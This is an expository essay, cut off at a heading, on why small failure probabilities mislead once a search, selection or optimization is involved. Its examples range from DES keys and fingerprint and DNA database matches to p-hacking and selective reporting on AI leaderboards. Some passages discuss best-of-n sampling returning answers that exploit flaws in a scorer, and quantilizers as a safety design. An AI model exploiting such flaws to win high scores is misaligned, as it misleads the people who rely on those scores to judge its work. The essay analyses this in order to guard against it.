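# When "It Would Be Unlucky" Arguments Fail: Safety Reasoning Under Selection and Optimization

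## What an argument from improbability assumes

To argue from improbability is to dismiss a danger because it requires a particular combination of circumstances whose probability, p, is too small to justify spending effort on it. An aircraft designer reasons this way when an accident would require two independent hydraulic systems to fail in the same hour, and so does a programmer who leaves a bug alone because only a bizarre input would trigger it. This reasoning is often good, because nobody could finish a bridge or a program if they first had to rule out every conceivable coincidence.

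The value of p depends on the random process assumed to produce the input. The programmer's bizarre input might come from ordinary users typing, a random-number generator or noise on a telephone line, and each would give a different p. The random process behind a quoted probability is its *reference distribution*, and the probability is reliable only to the extent that this distribution matches the inputs the system will receive.

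The probability distribution an argument assumes can differ from the actual one even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Security and Software Engineering*, a talk on why secure programs are hard to write, Bellovin (2001) described an encrypted version of telnet, an old program for logging in to remote computers. It used the DES cipher, whose keys have 56 secret bits, so a blind guess at a random key succeeds about once in 7 × 10^16 tries. The cipher library also expected eight parity bits, which serve only to catch errors, but the routine that generated the keys filled those bits at random. The library treated any key with bad parity as all zeros. Eight random bits are all correct once in 256 times, so with probability 255/256 a session ran under a constant key that anyone could know. The figure of one in 7 × 10^16 was correct only for the remaining sessions, which used random keys.

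That mismatch was an accident, but others arise from *search*, which is any process that tries or compares many possibilities and keeps some because of how they turn out, whether or not anyone intends harm. *Selection* is search that keeps some of an existing set of candidates and discards the rest, as when a company trains twenty models and releases the best. *Optimization* is search that uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is optimization because it repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers a little in whichever direction improves a score. An *adversary* is a searcher who wants the failure itself. Most searches have a different goal and are guided by a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what people really want. They reach the failure when it happens to score well. Some searches also get *partial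 feedback*, information that a failed attempt came close, which lets them proceed in small steps.

An argument from improbability usually makes a *no-search assumption*, which is that nothing chooses among the possibilities in a way correlated with the failure. When this assumption holds, p describes the *average case*, meaning behaviour over the reference distribution, and the average case is what matters. When it fails, the true risk can be anywhere up to the *worst case*, which is behaviour on the most damaging possibility. How high the risk is depends on the search, and can be estimated roughly with simple arithmetic.

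### Tries, selection and feedback

Take repetition first. If one try hits the failure with probability p, then N independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one hits with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 0.1 percent in a thousand independent tries, 9.5 percent in a hundred thousand and 63 percent in a million. In ten million tries, a hit is almost certain. For N tries that each have probability p, the chance of at least one hit never exceeds N × p, even when the tries depend on one another. A tiny p is therefore reassuring only if we also know roughly how large N is.

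A hit among many tries is harmless if the process discards it, but becomes a problem if the process selects for it. In best-of-n sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, the model writes n answers, a separate scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. Suppose that one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer to get the top rating. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever one turns up, so the formula above also gives the probability that the user receives it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states that the method's practical ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. The paper also notes a limit on best-of-n, which is that every answer it returns came from the original model, so it cannot produce anything the model would never have written.

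There is an exact version of this result. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n sampling, derives the probability that N draws followed by selection return a given answer y. Write P for the chance that a single draw is y, a for the chance that a draw scores strictly below y, and b for the chance that it scores no higher than y. The probability is

P × b^(N−1) × [1 + a/b + (a/b)^2 + … + (a/b)^(N−1)].

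Since b is at most 1 and a is at most b, the middle factor is at most 1 and the bracket, which has N terms, is at most N. Choosing the best of N therefore makes any answer at most N times as likely as it was before. For a trick that outscores everything else, b = 1 and a = 1 − P, so the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − P)^N, the probability of drawing the trick at least once in N draws. With sixteen draws, a one-in-a-million trick reaches the user at most sixteen times in a million, which is still rare enough for the argument from improbability to hold.

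Often nobody knows N, but somebody knows how picky the selection was. Suppose that a fraction p of all candidates would fail and that a selection step keeps a fraction q of them. Then

P(fails, given kept) = P(fails and kept) / P(kept)

≤ P(fails) / P(kept) = p/q.

The inequality holds because the candidates that fail and survive the cut cannot outnumber the candidates that fail. With p = 1 in a million and q = 1 in a thousand, as many as 1 in a thousand survivors may fail, which is a thousand times the original rate. The rate reaches this ceiling only if every failing candidate survives the cut. It stays at p if the selection is unrelated to failure, and drops below p if the selection competently screens out failures.

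The bound p/q is useful because its derivation needs only the two fractions, with no assumptions about motives or how the selector works. It also shows when a low initial failure rate stops being reassuring. If p is 1 in a million, two rounds of selection that each keep one candidate in a thousand make q = 1 in a million and p/q = 1, so every survivor might be a failure.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, used this arithmetic to propose a design for AI systems. A system that always takes the action with the highest expected score will take a freakish and harmful action if that action scores best. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, for instance one weighted by how likely a human would be to take each action, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction. According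 to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10 percent carries at most 10 times the expected cost of acting on the ordinary distribution directly, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. This is p/q again, with expected cost in place of the failure rate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why this works using a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even for someone who could not vouch for any particular apple. If the heap has a million apples, a random pick from the thousand shiniest is still safe at least 999 times in 1,000. Taking the shiniest apple carries no such guarantee, since it may be the rotten one.

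The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is known to be safe enough that its risk can be multiplied by 10 or 100. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate that risk or choose an acceptable level of it. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, which is expected because a small p accumulates over repeated trials. A good record under mild selection is also not strong evidence about harsh selection. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways in which selecting on a proxy can go wrong and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The adversarial kind comes last and is the hardest to observe while the optimization is still weak.

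Feedback changes the numbers most. A ten-digit code has 10^10 possible values, so a thief who tries one per second may need up to 317 years. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can find each digit in at most ten guesses and open the lock within 100 guesses, in under two minutes. Even if the lock only confirms each half of the code separately, the thief needs at most 200,000 guesses, or a little over two days.

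None of this changes the code, and a single blind guess still succeeds once in 10^10. For 100 tries, the formula for repeated independent tries gives a risk of one in a hundred million, even though the lock opens every time. The formula fails because the tries are no longer blind. The selection bound works better. Each confirmed digit keeps one in ten of the remaining codes, so ten digits make q = 10^−10 and p/q = 1. Gradient descent is like the thief's search at the clicking lock, because each step uses information about which small changes improve the score. The probability that a random setting of the network would do well is therefore a very poor guide to how soon training will find one that does.

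### One kilobyte of input

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the point numerically in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a computer security professional and a philanthropist. The philanthropist cannot see why security should be harder than other programming, since programmers already have to stop their software from crashing.

The professional asks her to imagine a system that takes in one kilobyte per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000, or roughly 10^2,400, possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the system do something its designer never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. If a billion inputs arrived every second, in a way that was uncorrelated with which inputs are bad, the expected number of bad inputs over the universe's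 first 14 billion years or so would be below 10^−2,273. An intelligent attacker who understands the system may nevertheless find one.

The dialogue does not explain how, but an example with the same sizes shows one way. Suppose an input is bad whenever 7,668 of its 8,000 bits take particular values. The other 332 bits are free, which gives about 10^100 bad inputs. Random traffic would have to match all 7,668 bits by luck, while someone who has read the code and worked out which bits matter can write them down. The probability of 10^−2,300 therefore measures how hard the bad inputs are to hit at random, not how hard they are to work out.

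Yudkowsky is right to write "may", because some rare inputs stay out of reach even for a searcher who knows exactly how the system works. The dialogue gives the example of standard password storage. A well-designed system keeps only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file still has nothing the system will accept as a password, unless a password was weak enough to guess. Improbability protects this system because there is a specific reason to think the search is hard. The case for the kilobyte system includes no such reason and rests only on the number of possible inputs.

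The philanthropist concludes that the difficulty lies in facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer. The professional corrects her, saying, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An attacker's intelligence is irrelevant if the system has no bad states. If it has some, it matters whether anything pushes the system towards them more than chance would. An attacker does this deliberately, but a selection process also does it, without any intent, if the bad states happen to score well. The p/q bound is the same in both cases, so the argument extends beyond computer security to processes in which nobody wishes anyone harm.

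The dialogue also addresses the habit of multiplying together the failure probabilities of several safeguards, which produces many of the smallest values of p. Multiplying is valid for safeguards that fail independently and by chance, but a search tends to find the one flaw that defeats them all. In the dialogue, the philanthropist suggests encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. The professional asks why not encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, he would find all seven once in ten million attempts. But a thief who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which gives him the other five. Extra layers can also add flaws, since the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the thief in. The dialogue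 still allows backup defences, as long as one main defence is meant to hold by itself.

Yudkowsky recommends removing the doubtful assumption from the design where possible, as the one-way hash removes the assumption that nobody will read the file. He describes a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight while no one was watching. The other person thought it unlikely that a system would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set amount until a programmer has checked it. This advice is hard to fault when the fix is easy. It helps less when every available design rests on some improbability, because designers then have to settle the size of p and the nature of the search by argument.

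### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The distinction is much older than the dialogue. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular account of cybernetics, the science of control and communication he founded, Wiener (1950) asked what kind of devil the scientist is up against. A Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win. He bluffs, keeps his methods secret and changes them as soon as anyone begins to see through them. An Augustinian devil is only the absence of order, or a measure of human weakness. He may be very hard to understand, but he does not change his ways to stay ahead. Wiener thought nature was an Augustinian devil, and quoted Einstein: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." He drew a practical consequence close to the difference between average case and worst case. A research physicist's success depends on his best moments because he can try again after a mistake,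 while a chess player's depends on his worst because his opponent is waiting for one.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish each other's identity. Experts kept making errors in these protocols, even though each has perhaps five messages. Anderson and Needham argued that the protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will, so the network behaves like a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance.

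One of their examples is a British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number beside it. Random damage to a strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact. A criminal with a card-encoding machine made that change deliberately, putting other people's account numbers on his own card and withdrawing their money with his own PIN.

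Another example is a protocol by Woo and Lam, in which a machine called Bob checks a user called Alice by passing her coded reply to a trusted server, which decodes it and sends back the result. The server's answer does not name Alice, so Bob matches it to his question only because it arrives shortly afterwards. On an ordinary network, that match would nearly always be correct. But an attacker can log on at about the same moment as Alice, swap the server's two answers, and pass for her. Putting the names in the messages fixes this, because Bob no longer has to rely on timing.

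Flaws like these can stay hidden for a long time. Anderson and Needham report that it took twelve years for anyone to notice the error in a 1982 protocol by Denning and Sacco, and seventeen years for one in a protocol that Needham himself had helped to design. The delays show that ordinary use reveals little about such flaws and that even capable people can be slow to find them. The existence of a flaw therefore does not determine how soon somebody will find it.

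In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, Schneier (1999) borrowed the phrase about Satan's computer to distinguish safety engineering, which guards against random faults, from security engineering, which has to deal with someone who forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way. He concluded that no amount of functional testing can uncover a security flaw. That is too strong, since testers do find some by accident, but his reasoning is sound: functional tests sample ordinary use, which is the wrong reference distribution. His later essay *The Security Mindset* explains that security work requires thinking about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. When Schneier heard about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought at once of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. People disagree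 about how far this mindset should spread beyond computer security.

Bellovin's slides contain the most compact statement of the idea. He wrote that ordinary assumptions about what is reasonable do not apply in security because "Your adversary is creating improbabilities." His example is the race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap within a tiny interval. A user might work for years without seeing one, but an attacker can rerun the program until the overlap occurs. This is the arithmetic of repeated tries, with the attacker deliberately choosing the number of tries. In the slide's next line, Bellovin adapts the Einstein remark that Wiener had quoted, writing that nature is subtle but not malicious, while the hackers are both.

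Wiener noticed a case that fits neither devil. Just when medicine seems to have conquered a disease, the germ may mutate and show traits that look as if someone had designed them to undo the victory. These traits need no designer, because germs vary, the drug kills most of them, and the resistant ones survive. This is selection in the plain sense of keeping a fraction q. Wiener set the case aside as a nuisance for the life sciences that physicists could ignore. He warned physicists against guarding everywhere against malice that is not there, because he thought they would spend most of their time on tricks nobody was going to play.

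## A fingerprint search that found the wrong man

A search can turn up a misleading coincidence even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In May 2004 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) jailed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Portland, Oregon, because its examiners were certain that he had left a fingerprint on a bag of detonators in Spain. The print belonged to someone else. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes the error in detail.

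On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and police sent images of these and other prints abroad through Interpol. At the FBI, a supervisor named Terry Green marked seven points on one of the prints from the bag. Points are what examiners call the places where a ridge in the skin ends or splits in two. He then ran the print through a computer system that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The system scores stored prints by their similarity to the submitted print and lists the highest-scoring ones for a person to examine.

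The print of Mayfield's left index finger came fourth on a list of 20. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that was later dropped. Green knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from. He found 15 points in common and declared a match. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience checked the comparison and agreed, and so did the head of Green's unit.

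The Spanish police made their own comparison and told the FBI in April that the result was negative. Two days later, the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and found nothing that tied him to the bombings, but arrested him on May 6 as a material witness. On May 19, Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert, concluded that the print was Mayfield's. By the next day, the Spanish police had told the FBI that it came from an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The court let Mayfield go home after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

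### Why four examiners agreed

Ten of Green's 15 points were real features of the print, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. They lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. The report's chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* calls this extremely unusual. The investigators found no systematic study of how often it happens, and the most similar prints they could find from different people shared no more than eight or nine points. Moses later explained that eight points had swayed him. He wrote that he "had never personally seen or read in the literature" of two people's prints sharing that many.

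Moses argued from improbability, but he used the wrong reference distribution. His own experience and the published examples covered pairs of prints that people had happened to compare, whereas the computer had picked Mayfield's print out of hundreds of millions because it resembled the one from Madrid. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote that such a search "is designed to find those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate the search returned had to be wrong, and the closest matches were the most misleading.

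Suppose, for illustration, that one finger in 100 million resembles the Madrid print closely enough to fool an expert. If detectives already have an innocent suspect, the chance that one of his ten fingers does so is one in 10 million, and an examiner could reasonably ignore that risk. But the FBI's system held about 470 million fingerprints. One would expect four or five such lookalikes among them, and the chance of at least one is about 99 percent. The search also ranks prints by resemblance, so the lookalikes are the ones it is most likely to return as candidates.

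The later checks added much less than they seemed to, because all four experienced examiners looked at the same pair of prints and were misled by something in them. Their agreement on a wrong answer would be a remarkable coincidence only if their errors were independent. Moses reached the same answer even though he had no colleague or employer at the FBI to please.

Once Green had noticed the resemblance, he also began to see similarities that weren't there. The other five of his 15 points don't match anything on Daoud's finger. After seeing Mayfield's prints, he changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked for the computer, which brought them closer to Mayfield's. Four of those five original readings were correct. This was a second round of selection, because Green kept the readings of a blurred mark that fit Mayfield's prints.

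One whole corner of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's. The examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. They accepted this explanation to avoid a single coincidence they considered too improbable, but the Inspector General thought it required "an extraordinary set of coincidences".

The Inspector General therefore concluded that more rigorous examination could have prevented the error. He did not blame excessive faith in the computer. Green knew that most searches lead nowhere, and he had searched at least seven other prints from Spain without declaring a match, but the resemblance between these two prints misled him.

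The investigators also interviewed Kenneth Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that looked into complaints of mistaken identifications. All but one of the 25 to 30 mistakes he had come across involved a candidate from a computer search. We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic, but to judge how much riskier searches are, we would also need to know what share of correct identifications start with a search.

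### Does a search weaken a DNA match?

Nobody could quantify the resemblance between Mayfield's fingerprint and Daoud's, but forensic scientists can estimate how rare a DNA profile is, so they can calculate how a database search affects the strength of the evidence. A profile records a person's genetic variants at several places in the genome, and the *random-match probability* is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random has the same profile. Experts have still disagreed sharply over how to present a match found by searching a database.

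The US National Research Council (NRC), an advisory body of scientists, addressed this problem in a 1996 report on DNA evidence. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of that report, compares a database search to repeatedly tossing 20 coins, which will eventually produce 20 heads by chance. Each profile in the database is another attempt, so the NRC recommended multiplying the random-match probability by the number of people in the database. This is the N × p bound from the previous section, which researchers also use when they test many hypotheses at once. A stricter NRC report from 1992 had advised using some parts of the profile to find the suspect and telling the court only about matches at other parts.

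Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, replied that a search slightly strengthens the evidence against the person it finds, because it also rules out everyone in the database who did not match. They asked readers to imagine a database of everyone on earth, with no laboratory errors. If exactly one person matches, that person must be the source. Yet a match somewhere in such a database is certain, so the argument for discounting matches found by a search would make this one worthless as evidence. The NRC recognised this exception and wrote that the analysis must change when a database covers a large share of the population.

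Suppose police test a man for reasons other than a database search, and his DNA matches. Balding and Donnelly also pointed out that if searching weakened a match, his lawyer could, oddly, demand a search of a large database and then argue that finding no one else had weakened the case against him.

Suppose 10 million people are equally likely to have left a bloodstain, and the random-match probability is one in a million. If police test one of them at random and he matches, we would expect about ten of the others to match too. He is one of about eleven equally likely candidates, so the probability that he left the stain is about 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

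Suppose instead that police search a database containing 300,000 of the 10 million and find exactly one match. The search clears the other 299,999 and leaves 9.7 million people untested, of whom we would expect about 9.7 to match. The probability that the matched person is the source is 1/(1 + 9.7), or 9.3 percent. As Balding and Donnelly argued, the search has made the case against him very slightly stronger.

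The NRC's rule turns the one-in-a-million figure into 0.3, which looks far weaker. But 0.3 answers a different question. It is an upper limit on the chance that the search would produce a match if the true source were not in the database at all. Balding and Donnelly noted that the two sides were testing different hypotheses. The strength of evidence for a hypothesis is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here are both calculations for the example:

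| Hypothesis | Odds before the search | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is someone in the database | 3 to 97 | about 3.3 | about 1 to 9.7 |
| The source is the person who matched | 1 to 9,999,999 | about 1.03 million | about 1 to 9.7 |

The evidence supports the first hypothesis much less strongly, but that hypothesis started out about 300,000 times more likely. Once exactly one person in the database has matched, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so their final odds must agree. A formula in an appendix to the NRC's own chapter also gives 9.3 percent. According to the abstract of *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003), another statistician, Stockmarr, had reached the opposite conclusion from Balding and Donnelly, although both sides used likelihood ratios. This can happen because a likelihood ratio depends on which hypotheses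 it compares.

Balding and Donnelly have the stronger argument for a trial, because the court has to decide about one person, not a database. The NRC's figure is more useful for deciding how to run searches. If a laboratory ran a thousand searches like this one for culprits who were not in the database, it should expect about 300 matches with innocent people.

A juror who hears "one in a million" may take it for the chance that the defendant is innocent, and a juror who hears 0.3 may conclude that he is 70 percent likely to be guilty. In the example, he is about 91 percent likely to be innocent. The first juror confuses the chance that the defendant would match if he were innocent with the chance that he is innocent given that he matches, a mistake the NRC called the prosecutor's fallacy.

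### What a search leaves out

Even if a lone suspect and a suspect from a database both come out at about 9 percent, the search matters because police rarely test a lone suspect at random. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) distinguishes a *confirmation case*, in which other evidence leads police to a suspect and DNA then confirms the suspicion, from a *trawl case*, in which the person became a suspect because of the database match.

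Suppose that in a confirmation case the other evidence has narrowed the field to 100 equally likely people, and police test one of them and find a match. The expected number of matches among the other 99 is only about 0.0001, so the probability that he is the source is about 99.99 percent. The DNA evidence is just as strong as in the earlier example, but here earlier evidence had already ruled out nearly everyone else. In a trawl, no earlier evidence has narrowed the field, and a jury used to confirmation cases may not notice this.

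The order of the evidence does not matter. Balding and Donnelly described a case in which a weak eyewitness identification leads to a DNA test, and another in which a DNA match leads police to the same weak eyewitness. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a jury should treat the cases alike. Police who start with a trawl, and so have no other evidence at first, can therefore make up for this by finding some afterwards. If they look and find only a good alibi, the case as a whole may be weak even though the match is strong.

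A rare enough profile can also make up the deficit without other evidence. Donnelly and Friedman reported that random-match probabilities of one in many billions were already common in 1999. If the figure in the example were one in 10 billion, the expected number of matches among the 9.7 million untested people would be about 0.001, and the person from the database would be the source with a probability of about 99.9 percent. The argument from improbability works here because p is so small that even a search of the whole population would probably not find a second match. These calculations leave out laboratory errors and close relatives, which become the main sources of doubt when chance matches are this rare.

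The fingerprint examiners did not know how rare the resemblance was, and they had no other evidence when they declared the match. The FBI later learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but neither fact placed him in Spain or near the detonators. The Inspector General concluded that such facts probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider the match.

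### Lookalikes and witnesses

Facial recognition has the problems of both the Mayfield search and the DNA trawl. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. If the culprit is not in the collection, it can return only lookalikes, and police may have no other evidence connecting a lookalike with the crime.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a facial recognition match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he accuses a detective of relying on the match alone. He also alleges in his complaint that the police department's own policy treated such matches only as leads. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution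 forbids arrests that rest only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came before any trial, so it did not settle whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

Some facial recognition cases follow the same pattern. McConvey (2026) reported in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, had treated candidates from the software as sufficient grounds for arrest. One of the people they wrongly arrested was a 38-year-old father, called "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that a Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after what her lawsuit describes as a false match. She alleges that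 police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. That count is not an error rate, because it leaves out searches that led to the right person or to no arrest. It also leaves out any undiscovered wrongful arrests.

Asking a witness to corroborate a facial recognition match may help very little. Suppose a witness would pick out the real culprit 80 percent of the time and a random innocent person 2 percent of the time. If the other evidence gives a suspect a 10 percent chance of being guilty, a positive identification raises it to 82 percent. Now suppose the suspect came from a facial recognition search and, if innocent, is a lookalike whom the witness would pick out 40 percent of the time. The same identification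 then raises the chance of guilt only to 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real, because the software has already selected for the resemblance that the witness is checking. Moses was in much the same position when he compared Mayfield's fingerprint with the Madrid print.

Donnelly and Friedman also warned that when a trawl identifies a suspect, naming that person can influence the evidence people produce afterwards. A witness who knows that police already have someone in mind may be more likely to see a likeness. Facts unrelated to appearance, such as where the suspect was at the time, are better corroboration. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

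## Reporting the best of many results, from p-values to AI leaderboards

A significance test is an argument from improbability. Suppose a psychologist plays music to one group of people and not to another, and the first group does better on a memory test. She calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the music had no effect. By convention, she can call the result significant if p is below 0.05. This rule limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent when there is no effect, provided she runs a single test chosen in advance.

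If she instead runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If she publishes only the significant result, her readers see a p-value below 0.05 and cannot know about the other 19 tests. They judge the result as if nobody had searched for it, just as the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case judged a resemblance.

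### Flexible analysis

Researchers can run many tests without thinking of it as a search. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated this with 20 undergraduates, who listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's age, but the researchers got this result from real students and a legitimate statistical method by using their freedom in how they collected and analysed the data.

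They then measured how often such freedom produces false positives by simulating experiments in which no effect existed. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people, and the simulated researcher could make up to four kinds of choice. The table gives the share of 15,000 simulated experiments in which at least one analysis reached p < 0.05.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
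|---|---|
| A. Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people to each group if the first test is not significant, and test again | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

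Using all four freedoms is about as likely to produce a false positive as running 18 independent tests. A stricter threshold of p < 0.01 lowers the false-positive rate to 21.5 percent, still more than 21 times the nominal 1 percent.

Checking the results during data collection can greatly increase false positives by itself. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each new person per group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22 percent of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 percent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results. A company that retrains a model until it passes a safety check follows a similar stopping rule.

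According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many articles have cited Simmons and colleagues to suggest that a high proportion of psychology's published results are false. The simulations cannot establish that, because the 60.7 percent figure applies only when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms, and the simulations do not measure how often either condition holds.

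Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers choose a stopping rule in advance, list every variable and condition, and report what happens without any exclusions or statistical controls. These disclosures give readers a rough idea of N, the number of tries.

But counting the tests is not always enough. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test, if the data influenced the choice of test. Suppose a researcher expects a drug to help but has not said which patients it will help. She sees a larger difference among the women in her study than among the men, so she tests only the women. If the men had shown the larger difference, she would have tested them instead. If the drug does nothing and the two groups are the same size, her single test gives a false positive 9.75 percent of the time, the same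 as if she had run both tests and reported the better one.

The p-value is wrong because it is calculated as if she would test the women every time she repeated the study, when her choice of test would actually change with the data. She may be honest and never suspect this, since she ran only one test. In the blog post *questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) applied the point to a study whose researchers could have chosen differently which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study. He thought their analysis depended on the data whether or not they had been "mining" it.

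### Twenty-seven private models

AI companies also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model, much like a chess rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The abstract of the later conference version attributes the 27 only to "one provider".

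Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and their scores differ only because of chance in the voting. A score's typical chance error is its *standard error*. Each version has about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46 percent. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors above its true level, so the company can expect a higher score without improving the model.

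Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of error. Arena's stronger criticism was that the size of the gain in the paper's simulation depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. They gave the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another.

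Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good models should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so this estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 27 versions, the gain would then be about 10 points. Cohere's identical copies had wider margins of error, which suggest a standard error of about 11 points and a gain of about 22 points for 27 versions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes a model has received when its score appears. Even 10 points could move a model up a place or two where the leaderboard is crowded.

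Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best models, and that new votes after release soon remove any bias. Both points have some merit. If the versions differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average as well as luckier. If the true differences are about as large as the chance errors, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. The other half is luck, which new votes correct, though only gradually if Arena counts them together with the old ones. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores, so that every private result would become public.

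They also disagreed about fairness. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some companies knew about the option.

The calculation for 27 versions assumes independent errors. That is reasonable on Chatbot Arena, where different users vote on each version, but less so on a fixed list of questions, where versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Outsiders cannot observe that correlation and usually do not know how many versions a company tested. Yang and Chen therefore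 calculated how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing.

### Learning from the test set

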